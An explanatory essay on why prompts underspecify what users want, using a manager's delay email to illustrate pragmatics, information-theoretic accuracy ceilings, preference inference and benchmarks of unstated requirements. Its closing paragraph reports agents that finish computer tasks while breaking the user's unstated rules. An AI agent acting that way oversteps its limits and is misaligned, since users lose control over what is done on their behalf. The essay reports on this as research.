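# Can AI systems infer what a user wants from context they never see? The limits of the prompt as a specification

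## What a prompt leaves out, and why people leave it out

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Companies build AI assistants on such models, and people use the assistants to draft letters, analyse documents, write software and carry out longer tasks using other programs. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: the user's message, the earlier turns of the conversation, any attached files, and any instructions from the assistant's developer. Training also gives the model broad general knowledge, which is enough to describe how delivery contracts usually work but normally includes nothing about the contract that one firm signed last spring, or about one person's reasons for asking.

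Facts of that sort often decide which answer is good. Working out what somebody wants from a few words is a much older problem than AI. Philosophers and psychologists had long studied it in human conversation before AI researchers took it up as an engineering problem. These researchers study how much an assistant can infer, what it should search for, and when it should stop and ask.

### An email about a delayed release

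A manager at a software company asks an AI assistant to "write an email telling our client the release slips two weeks." The request is clear, and any current model will return a polite, competent email. But the manager has left out at least three things, any of which could make it the wrong email to send.

The contract with the client may include a clause that starts a penalty on the day the client receives written notice of a delay. The manager would then do better to telephone first or have a lawyer check the wording, and the assistant's most useful reply would be a warning with the draft attached. This clause is part of the organisational context, which means the rules, history, people and habits of the user's workplace that affect what a good result is.

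The manager's superiors also judge the manager on whether the client renews. That is an incentive, meaning something the user or someone else involved stands to gain or lose from an outcome. A two-line notice with the new date would be accurate, but the client might not renew after receiving it. An email written to help secure the renewal would say more about the cause of the delay and what the client gets in the meantime.

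Finally, the manager may half-consciously want the client to accept a smaller first release, with the finished parts delivered on the original date and the rest later. The manager has never told anyone this and might not put it that way if asked. This is a tacit goal, one that guides the user's judgement but that the user hasn't stated and may be unable to. An email that apologises and promises the whole product in two weeks works against this goal.

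All of these are hidden context, meaning facts that bear on what the user wants but that the model has not received. Whether a fact is hidden depends on the prompt. If the manager pastes in the contract, the penalty clause is no longer hidden, but the other two facts still are.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, compares the model to "a brilliant but new employee who lacks context on your norms and workflows". It recommends showing the prompt to a colleague who has little context on the task, because if the colleague would be confused, the model will be too. This test is good for catching muddled instructions, but it would not catch the manager's problem, because a colleague from another department would find nothing confusing in the sentence and would write the same plain notice.

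### Intent and purpose

A user's intent is the task they want done, which the prompt may express only in part, and their purpose is what they want the result for. When a manager asks for an email to a client about a delay, the intent is to get an email whose content and wording the manager would be glad to have sent, and the purpose may be to keep the client.

Two people can share a task without sharing a purpose. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) described two people who both want a car mended, though each may plan to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. The person passing the tools doesn't need to know where the car is going. The same is true of many requests to an assistant. Someone who wants a date converted to another format, for example, loses nothing by keeping the reason private.

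In other cases the purpose changes what counts as doing the task well. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a developer who tells a model never to use ellipses. It recommends explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. That reason also rules out things the developer did not think to forbid, such as tables, which sound wrong when read aloud.

Developers already want their models to serve users' purposes as well as follow their instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic intends its models to behave, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and ties it to care for people's "deep interests and intentions". This defines the model's aim but adds no information about any particular user, so even a model that aims perfectly at the manager's deeper intentions has only one sentence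 to infer them from.

### Ambiguous requests and underspecified requests

An ambiguous request can be read in more than one way, while an underspecified request omits something needed to satisfy it, whether or not it is also ambiguous. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. "Help me work on this text" is ambiguous because it could ask for a translation or a summary. "Recommend a laptop" has only one reading, but nobody can answer it well without knowing the budget and what the laptop is for. The same researchers analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information.

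Papers differ on how ambiguity relates to underspecification. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) follows linguists in treating underspecification as the wider category. Every ambiguous sentence is underspecified in this sense, because something outside the language has to settle the reading, but an underspecified sentence may have only one reading. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) likewise counts ambiguous words and references as one type of underspecification. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead treat the two as separate. They define an ambiguous request as one with several valid readings, each with its own complete answer, and an underspecified request as one that cannot be solved without the missing information.

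*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which lies in the language itself, from underspecification, which lies in the interaction between a query and its context. The same sentence can therefore be complete for one recipient and incomplete for another. An account director who negotiated the contract could act on the manager's request as it stands.

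Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define underspecification formally in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* They represent a problem as a set of variables, the constraints that link them, the values already known, and a target variable whose value the answer must state. A problem is fully specified if the target has the same value in every full assignment that fits the constraints and the known values, and underspecified if the target has more than one value across those assignments. For example, someone who knows only that an animal can swim cannot tell whether it is a penguin or a dolphin.

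The same test works on the email, where the target is the email the manager would most want to send. The manager's sentence could be written whether or not there is a penalty clause, and the best email differs between the two cases, so the request is underspecified even though it has one plain meaning. The definition requires someone to list the variables beforehand, which is easy for a guessing game but much harder for a manager's work, where the assistant may not know which variables exist.

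Some gaps are harmless, and Pu and colleagues identify them by experiment. They take a complete task, delete part of its description, and give what remains to agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. If every run fails, the deleted part was critical. If some runs succeed but the outcomes differ, the gap left the result to chance. If every run succeeds with the same outcome, the agents could fill the gap without help.

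Their procedure also produced requests that still seemed complete after a detail was removed. Deleting the age range from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request to find all users, which is a valid but different task. Pu and colleagues filter such cases out, which is reasonable because they want tasks that are visibly or at least demonstrably incomplete. For somebody using an assistant, these may be the worst gaps, because nothing in the wording shows that something is missing. The manager's request is an example, since it reads as a complete request for a plain notice of delay.

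### Why speakers say so little

Research on conversation suggests that people like the manager leave things out mostly because of habits that serve them well with other people, rather than out of carelessness.

Grice held that talk is normally cooperative, and that speakers and listeners expect certain standards of each other. Two of these standards are that a speaker should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and that they should give no more than that. He compared this to repair work, where someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice had doubts about the second standard, since one could say that too much information only wastes time. But he also saw that it can mislead, because listeners may assume the speaker had a particular reason for adding it. If a manager reminds a colleague of a clause they both know by heart,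 the colleague will wonder what has gone wrong with the contract.

How much a speaker needs to say depends on what the listener already knows. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the term common ground for two people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. It argues that speakers cannot add to common ground just by saying something. They also need evidence that the other person has understood, and getting that evidence is called grounding. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it. People stop seeking this evidence when they believe they understand each other well enough for their current purposes.

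Speakers can have a reason to say too little on purpose. According to Clark and Brennan, people in conversation try to minimise their combined work, and composing a flawless utterance is often more work than offering a rough one and letting the listener help repair it. Sometimes the speaker also doesn't know enough about the listener to compose a flawless one. In one experiment, a participant trying to identify an abstract figure for a partner described it as a person ice skating with two arms, ending on a rising tone that invited the partner to object if the description was inadequate.

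Seeing the same things also helps people understand each other. In *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004) had pairs of people build a puzzle together with no shared view of the work, a shared view that updated immediately, or one that lagged. A shared view let partners follow the state of the task and establish understanding with less effort. The puzzle was a physical task, so the result applies to email only by analogy, but the analogy is fair because colleagues in an office sit through the same meetings and hear the same client's name come up.

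Omission usually works between colleagues because they share a workplace, which supplies most of what the speaker leaves out, and they can ask about the rest. A colleague who receives the manager's request might walk over and say, "In writing? Have you looked at the contract?" Language models have historically been poor at asking such questions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier study of conversation logs in which humans were 15 times more likely than models to produce clarifications and follow-up questions.

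Prompting an assistant removes much of the shared workplace but keeps the form of a conversation. This causes trouble because, as Clark and Brennan observe, an appropriate reply is ordinarily excellent evidence of understanding. A fluent, fitting email from an assistant looks like such evidence, so the manager has little reason to suspect that the assistant wrote it without taking the penalty clause into account.

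### The curse of knowledge

Speakers could correct for all this if they accurately judged how much a listener doesn't know. They tend not to, because people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge.

The best-known demonstration is Newton's Stanford doctoral dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions* (1990). *The Curse of Knowledge* (Heath and Heath, 2006) describes the design. Newton assigned some participants to tap the rhythm of a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday", on a table, and others to listen and name the song. Before the listeners guessed, Newton asked the tappers how likely the listeners were to guess correctly. The tappers predicted 50%, but the listeners named only 3 of 120 songs, or 2.5%, so the tappers overestimated their success by a factor of 20.

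Heath and Heath explain the gap by noting that the tapper cannot help hearing the tune along with the taps, while the listener hears something like bizarre Morse code. We can't assume that the error is as large for prompts, because a typed sentence conveys much more than a rhythm without a melody, but people err in the same direction when they write. In the five experiments of *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), people tended to overestimate how effectively they could communicate over email, and two of the experiments traced this overconfidence to the difficulty of leaving one's own perspective. Zhang and colleagues blame the same bias for incomplete queries to assistants, arguing that users leave constraints unstated because they assume the model shares context it does not have.

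The curse of knowledge is a good explanation for the missing penalty clause, at least if the manager has the contract in mind while typing. It explains the other omissions less well. A manager may know that a renewal is at stake and prefer not to type it. Users may also not know which details a task needs, as Pu and colleagues note of workplace requests. The wish for a smaller first release is even harder to explain this way, because the manager has not put it into words even privately. Better prompting habits would recover the clause and perhaps the renewal, but would probably miss the tacit goal.

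### Inferring, looking up and asking

In an example from Grice, A asks B how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. B replies that he's doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. A may understand from the context what B is hinting at, or may have to ask. An AI assistant can also infer what a user means from context or ask, and it can often search files, calendars and past correspondence that its developer has connected it to.

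A model can infer a missing fact from the prompt and general knowledge, look it up in a record the prompt did not include, or ask the user about it before answering or acting. The facts behind the manager's email call for different methods. Many contracts contain a penalty for delay, so a model can infer that this one might, but it has to look at the contract to find out. It can reasonably guess that a manager who looks after a client cares about the renewal, and a short question would confirm it. The wish for a smaller release is not recorded in any file, and a question will reveal it only if it helps the manager notice the wish.

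Developers can already steer an assistant towards inferring missing details, looking them up or asking the user for them. One sample instruction in Anthropic's guide directs the model, where intent is unclear, to infer the most useful likely action and to use tools to discover missing details "instead of guessing". It doesn't mention asking the user. Of the three, inference requires the least effort from the user, who does nothing further, and it needs no access to anyone's files. How much a model can infer depends on how much the prompt's wording reveals about the facts behind it.

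## How much a prompt alone can settle

Suppose two managers at different companies type identical one-sentence requests about a delayed release into the same assistant, with no attachments. Only one of their contracts has a penalty clause.

The model receives the same text from both managers. Most assistants pick their words partly at random, so the managers may get different emails, but any given email is as likely for one as for the other. If the assistant writes a plain notice nine times out of ten, it does so even for the manager who is about to trigger a penalty. Any change that makes plain notices rarer for that manager also makes them rarer for the one who wanted a plain notice.

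This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds for a model of any size. It also holds when the model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning starts from the same text. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) base the argument on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory that processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source. They call it task aliasing when different tasks reach the model as the same input. In their example, a patient reports pain on a ten-point scale, and true severities of 0.31 and 0.39 are both reported as a 4. Given only the 4, the best estimate is the middle of the range of severities reported that way, and learning from more patients doesn't reduce the remaining error.

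The prompts have to be identical, including any notes from earlier conversations that the assistant's software adds. If only one manager's stored profile mentions penalty clauses, the model receives two different prompts and can treat the two managers differently.

### The best possible hit rate

Suppose everyone who sends the bare sentence wants one of three things. Half want a plain notice, 30% want a notice worded to avoid the penalty, and 20% want an email that makes it easier to propose a smaller first release. These figures are illustrative. Suppose also, for now, that an email written for one of these intents doesn't satisfy the other two.

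The assistant writes the three kinds of email with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, which cannot vary with the manager's situation. Its hit rate is therefore 0.5q₁ + 0.3q₂ + 0.2q₃. This is a weighted average of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it is at most 0.5, which the assistant reaches only by writing a plain notice every time. More generally, the best possible hit rate is the probability of the most likely intent given the prompt.

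An assistant can easily do worse than this ceiling. If it wrongly believes that penalty clauses are the usual case, it will be right 30% of the time. If it knows the true proportions but varies its guesses to match them, it will be right 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%, of the time. A more capable model can close these gaps, but even a perfect one would be right only 50% of the time. Models often have room to improve well before they reach any ceiling. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) report that the models they tested found the intended task only 22–32% of the time on average, even with the chance to ask questions, compared with 48% for people.

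The misses also affect the same people every time. An assistant at the ceiling writes every manager a plain notice, so those who want something else never get it, however often they retry with the same words.

### Uncertainty in bits and Fano's inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty of a set of intents with probabilities pᵢ is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. For the email, the three terms are about 0.50, 0.52 and 0.46, which add up to about 1.49 bits. Three equally likely intents would give 1.58 bits.

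With three intents and known probabilities, the ceiling is simply the largest of them. For real requests nobody has such a list, but researchers can sometimes estimate the total uncertainty, and Fano's inequality converts that into a minimum rate of error. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) gives the version for the best single guess:

H ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1)

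Here H is the uncertainty about the intent once the assistant has the prompt, K is the number of possible intents, and e is the probability that the best guess is wrong. The uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong is h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The proof in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) shows where the two terms on the right come from. Identifying the true intent includes learning whether the guess was wrong, which accounts for h(e). If it was wrong, identifying which of the other K − 1 intents was the true one adds at most log₂(K − 1) bits.

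For the email, K is 3 and log₂(2) is 1, so the condition becomes 1.49 ≤ h(e) + e. An error rate of 0.4 is too low, since it gives only 1.37. The two sides are equal when e is about 0.49, so no assistant can have a lower error rate than that. The exact minimum is 0.5. The bound is slightly lower because it allows for all the wrong answers being equally likely. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) works out this source of slack in detail. In the example, the two remaining intents have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. If both were 0.25, the uncertainty would be 1.5 bits and Fano's inequality would give exactly 0.5.

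Mguni and colleagues use the same inequality for larger families of tasks. Suppose K tasks are equally likely and at most B bits about the task reach the part of the system that performs it. The system then mistakes the task with probability at least 1 − (B + 1)/log₂ K. Their full result multiplies this bound by the smallest average loss from giving two different tasks the same answer, and by the share of requests that belong to the family. With 1,000 tasks, the formula guarantees some error until the prompt conveys almost nine bits about which one the user means. The bound is weak with three tasks. If the prompt gives no information about which one the user wants, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 37%, but the true minimum is 67%.

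B measures information about the task, not length, so a longer prompt doesn't necessarily increase it. For example, attaching a forty-page style guide to the manager's request would not reveal the penalty clause.

### What the contract adds

In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) use Fano's inequality to study how well any system can recover a speaker's meaning from the words alone. They split the uncertainty about that meaning into two parts. The first remains even for a listener who knows the context, and they assume it is usually small. The second is uncertainty that context resolves but the words cannot.

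The manager's contract is a piece of context, and its contribution is easy to calculate if we assume that it has a penalty clause exactly when the manager wants the second kind of email. In practice this won't always hold, because some managers whose contracts have the clause will have forgotten it. The table gives the probability of each intent before and after the assistant reads the contract, under this assumption.

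| Intent | Prompt only | Contract has the clause | Contract has no clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain notice | 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Notice worded to avoid the penalty | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Opening for a smaller release | 0.20 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Best possible hit rate | 50% | 100% | 71% |

The assistant finds the clause in 30% of cases and is then always right. In the other 70%, it guesses a plain notice and is right 71% of the time. This raises the ceiling on its accuracy to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.714, or 80%. Reading the contract removes 0.88 of the 1.49 bits of uncertainty. The other 0.60 bits remain because the contract doesn't identify the managers who want a smaller release.

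Cheng and Cotterell also tested their bound on about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so someone asking a dinner companion for chewing gum can leave out the "you". A fifth of the lines had a dropped pronoun. A crude rule, which uses the stated pronoun if there is one and "I" otherwise, was right 85% of the time, while the theoretical ceiling was about 94%. Classifiers using the internal states of six models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, did little better than the crude rule. Cheng and Cotterell think larger models might come closer to the ceiling. They suspect that viewers recover the missing pronoun from what they see on screen and know about the characters. The test is harder than most uses of an assistant because the models received each line without the surrounding conversation.

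### Clues, averages and hedged replies

Real requests usually contain more clues than the bare sentence does. Suppose the word "carefully" appears in 60% of requests from managers who need to avoid a penalty, and in 10% of requests from everyone else. A quarter of all requests then contain the word. In those requests, the chance that the manager needs to avoid a penalty rises from 30% to 72%. In requests without it, the chance that the manager wants a plain notice rises from 50% to 60%. An assistant that uses the clue is right 63% of the time (0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.60).

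Clues like this probably explain much of why models do well on some tests of implied meaning. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that the wording in those tests carries a lot of information about what the speaker meant. The ceiling still applies to each prompt, though, and it is now 60% for managers who don't write "carefully". Some of these managers have a penalty clause, and the assistant is now more confident when it gets their email wrong.

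A model also has to interpret the clue correctly. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) warns that a model may change its answer when the user's intent is the same, because it has learned to associate superficial features of the wording with different responses. Adding facts to a prompt can also shift the answers in an unhelpful direction. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), researchers tested whether adding "I love music." to a prompt would make a model name less common albums, but its answers concentrated on *The Dark Side of the Moon*. When the prompt also described the user as female, *Rumours* appeared as a second answer, while describing the user as male changed nothing.

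Models learn a great deal about people in training, possibly including that they most often want plain notices, so they can fill a gap in a prompt with what people usually want. For many everyday requests, this is enough. If 98% of people who ask to convert a date want the same format, a model can satisfy up to 98% of them from the prompt alone.

But knowledge of people in general only helps a model reach the ceiling. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that when a user omits a constraint, the information is missing from the conversation, and the model falls back on the "average user". A larger model then fits the average user better, which doesn't help anyone whose wishes are unusual. As evidence, they reanalyse the earlier study of models that get lost in conversation and find that models of very different sizes each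 lose around 60% of their performance when users give instructions piecemeal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the simulated users in that study reveal the missing pieces as the conversation goes on, so some of the loss must come from models mishandling information they have already received.

The calculation so far counted each email as a hit or a miss, but a single reply may serve several intents. Suppose the assistant writes a plain notice, warns the manager to check the contract for a penalty before sending it, and adds an optional paragraph offering the finished parts on the original date. If a perfect reply scores 1, this one might score 0.9 for a manager who wanted a plain notice, since there is more to read and delete, 0.8 for the manager with the penalty clause, and 0.5 for the one hoping for a smaller release. Its expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5,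 or 0.79, well above the 0.5 from always writing a plain notice.

Mguni and colleagues assume that no single response can be right for two intents at once, so their theorem doesn't cover a good deal of office work. A more general ceiling still applies, which is the highest expected value that any one reply can achieve given the probabilities of the intents. In the example it is at least 0.79, and complete knowledge of the intent would raise it to 1. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) calculates the value of a question in the same way, by comparing the best result with and without an extra piece of information.

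A hedged reply also depends on the model identifying the possible intents and on the user reading the reply and choosing a version. An agent that sends the email itself has to settle on one version.

### Whether past choices reveal what a user wants

An assistant could keep a record of each user's past choices. Liu and colleagues propose something similar, in which a second model rewrites each request using guidelines drawn from past successful and failed conversations. A record affects the calculation in the same way as the contract. If this manager has responded to most earlier delays by proposing a partial delivery, the probability of the third intent might rise from 0.2 to 0.7, which would make the ceiling 70%. Averaged over users, a record can't lower the ceiling, because the assistant could always ignore it.

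With a long enough record, an assistant could perhaps learn what the manager values and then work out the right email even for a client and a contract it has never seen. Researchers study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a person's goals from their behaviour. They represent the goals as a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even in the favourable case where the person always acts optimally. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. They suggested heuristics for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring a reward function under which the person's actual behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

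The manager's record could easily have this problem. It might contain twenty plain notices, all sent to clients whose contracts had no penalty clause. A manager who cares about penalties and one who doesn't would both have sent those emails, so twenty more of the same kind would not show whether this manager cares.

More varied evidence can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that an observer can recover the reward if the same person acts in sufficiently different environments, or gives later rewards two different weights. Here that would mean including some contracts with penalty clauses in the record. Their result applies to entropy regularisation, a model of behaviour in which people tend towards better actions but choose with some randomness of a known form.

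People also make systematic mistakes. Suppose the record shows that the manager sent a plain notice under a contract with a penalty clause and paid the penalty. The manager may have thought a quick, frank notice was worth the money, or may have forgotten to check the contract. The first explanation suggests sending another plain notice next time, and the second suggests warning the manager.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this difficulty is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the person's goals into actions and includes all their biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observation doesn't help, because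 the proof already assumes an observer who can predict everything the person will do.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that some absurd explanations take little more description than the behaviour itself. In one, the manager wants exactly what they did and achieves it perfectly. In another, the manager wants nothing and acts out of habit. In a third, the manager wants the opposite of everything they did and always fails. Reversing both the goals and the planner in any sensible explanation also produces one that fits the same behaviour and is almost as simple.

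The proof depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, though good arguments support it. Explaining someone's biases takes a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that enough data and a few of what they call normative assumptions will make the task possible. These are assumptions that observation alone doesn't supply. An example would be that someone who pays an avoidable penalty probably regrets it. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point to an early attempt that starts from a roughly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. Language models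 have presumably absorbed many normative assumptions from human writing, so they are in a better position than the blank observer in the proof.

For an email assistant, the theorem matters less in practice than it might seem. A record can predict which draft the manager will accept without establishing why, and for routine work that prediction is often all the assistant needs. It is not enough when the assistant is supposed to improve on the manager's habits, for instance by catching a clause the manager always forgets.

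### Incomplete contracts

People usually delegate work to each other with instructions that leave out most of what matters. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on that work to argue that AI designers should expect gaps in what they specify, because people have never managed to write complete contracts either.

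The parties to a contract can't foresee everything, and writing down what they do foresee takes effort. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. A manager who gives an AI system a rough one-sentence prompt and plans to correct the draft is doing much the same, but this works only for faults the manager will notice.

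Contracts with gaps still work because people fill the gaps from outside the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room with a person paid to do the same job. When a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. The person's contract doesn't cover vases either, but the person walks around it, knowing that the employer, a court or the neighbours would treat care for the vase as part of the deal, and that breaking it could cost money or damage the person's reputation. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

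Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a similar ability to consult the norms around them. They don't think designers can solve the problem with a fixed list of norms, because the right answer changes with the setting. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the vase doesn't matter, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients.

A model can use shared norms to fill gaps in a prompt that nearly everyone would fill the same way. Hardly any manager wants an email that insults the client or reveals another customer's business, so a model can avoid both without instructions. Norms help much less when reasonable people in the same role want different things because their situations differ. For example, it is widely accepted good practice to check the contract before giving written notice of a delay, so a careful assistant would look for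 a penalty clause, but it would need the contract to know whether there is one.

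## How models fill the gaps, and whether they notice them

A model that lacks a fact still has to write something, so it fills the gap with a guess. If it doesn't tell the user, the guess is a silent assumption. For example, an assistant that writes a plain notice of delay has silently assumed that there is no penalty clause, or that the manager has already dealt with it.

Researchers can measure how often models' unstated assumptions are right by leaving requirements out of prompts and checking whether the models meet them anyway.

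### Meeting requirements that nobody stated

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, did this for three jobs that a company might give a model: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They compiled 20 requirements for each job from published prompts, a model's list of things that could go wrong, and mistakes smaller models made. Three people picked the requirements they considered important, such as opening with a summary or warning travellers about the weather.

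The researchers then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the twenty requirements, and rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in the same number of prompts. They checked the outputs with short programs or with a language model that followed a written plan for each requirement. In a sample that people also checked, the language model's judgments matched theirs 95.6% of the time. This design let the researchers compare how the same model treats a requirement when the prompt states it and when it doesn't.

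The three models in the main comparison, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, were on average 22.6% less likely to meet a requirement when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, they met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, and lowest, at 22.9%, for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as "Warn the user if the contract penalises written notice".

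Yang and colleagues chose requirements that many developers would share, so their 41.1% figure mostly measures how well models have learned common expectations. It is not the chance that a model guesses what a particular user wants. A fact about one firm's contract, for example, is much harder to guess. But the 98% standard is strict, and a model that met an unstated requirement nine times out of ten would fall short of it. The three models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest guessed more requirements than the weakest, so current models would probably score higher.

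Developers seem poor at predicting which requirements they need to state. When a prompt didn't mention requirements that real developers had included in theirs, models met 65.2% of them.

### Guesses that change with the next update

A developer who finds that an assistant does something useful without an instruction may leave the instruction out, and the behaviour may later disappear. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, and found that 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy when the model changed, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for example, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another.

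Large losses were uncommon even for unstated requirements, so the doubled risk is a doubling of a small number. It matters because these losses are hard to spot. Developers usually look for faults by reading some outputs, and Yang and colleagues calculate how many they would need to read. Suppose a requirement is relevant to a certain share of requests, the model violates it in a certain share of those, and the reader notices a certain share of the violations. Multiplying the three shares gives p, the chance that any one output reveals the fault. For a 95% chance of catching it, the developer must read

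N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

outputs. If the requirement is relevant to 20% of requests, and the model violates it half the time and the reader always notices, p is 0.1 and N is 29.

In the delayed release example, suppose that 30% of managers need to avoid a penalty, as assumed earlier, and that the assistant always writes a plain notice. A reviewer who has each contract would notice every failure, so p is 0.3 and nine emails are enough. A reviewer who sees only the emails might suspect one failure in ten, because the plain notices look fine. Then p is 0.03, and the reviewer would have to read 99 emails.

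### Why stating everything did not reliably help

Putting every requirement in the prompt is only a partial remedy, because models follow requirements less reliably when many are stated together. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, models met them 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

Some of the requirements conflicted. Making a product description easy to skim, for instance, can clash with other formatting rules. But models also dropped requirements that didn't obviously conflict with the rest. GPT-4o used analogies and examples 81.3% less often. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a limited ability to follow many instructions at once, which may be less of a problem for newer models.

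They also tried prompt optimisers, programs that automatically rewrite a prompt to improve the results. Two existing optimisers helped with some jobs and not others. Two new ones, which checked each requirement separately, raised Llama 3.3's accuracy by 4.8% on average. One of these only chose which requirements to state, and it made the prompts more than 40% shorter. Leaving out a requirement can therefore be sensible, provided the developer keeps checking that the model still meets it.

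### Taking context away from professional tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) includes a separate experiment on what happens when prompts for whole pieces of professional work leave out details. For the main study, experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts compared the models' results with a human professional's without knowing which was which. The prompts normally contain the full context, but for the separate experiment the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts no longer explained where to find particular data in the attached files or how to approach the problem, or described in detail how the result should look.

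GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. Some of that context was still in the attached files. The experiment therefore mixes gaps that GPT-5 could have filled by reading the files with gaps it could fill only by guessing, such as a preferred format. It also provides little evidence about tacit goals, because GDPval excludes tasks that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

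In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) instead added detail to 653 real questions, posted with photos on Korean online forums. Many were as vague as "How do I remove this?" A model rewrote each question to make it explicit, and people checked the rewrites. The rewrite of that question asked how to remove the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hook. The researchers scored answers against a checklist of the points that a correct answer needed.

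Spelling out the question raised the scores of six models by 7.8 to 21.7 points. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. In a pilot with 100 English questions, the gains were only 3.2 to 6.6 points.

Much of this improvement probably came from helping models use information they had already received, rather than from supplying missing facts, which would explain why the smallest model gained most. The rewrites also described what the photo showed, and the models already had the photo. In the ceiling-hook example, a person looking at the picture would have learned little from the new wording.

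Choi and colleagues also let GPT-5 search the web. With search, it scored 55.6% on the original questions, still below the 57.6% it scored on the rewritten versions without search. A model can't search usefully for an answer to "How do I remove this?" until it works out what the question is about.

### Finished work that breaks an unstated rule

A developer can at least see from poor scores that something is wrong. It is more awkward when an agent completes a task in a way the user would have forbidden.

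*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured these outcomes separately in recent models, including GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3. It took 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory, and made the goal, the context or the constraints either vague or absent. It then checked whether agents finished the original task and whether they obeyed its original rules. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the rules fell by 73.0 points.

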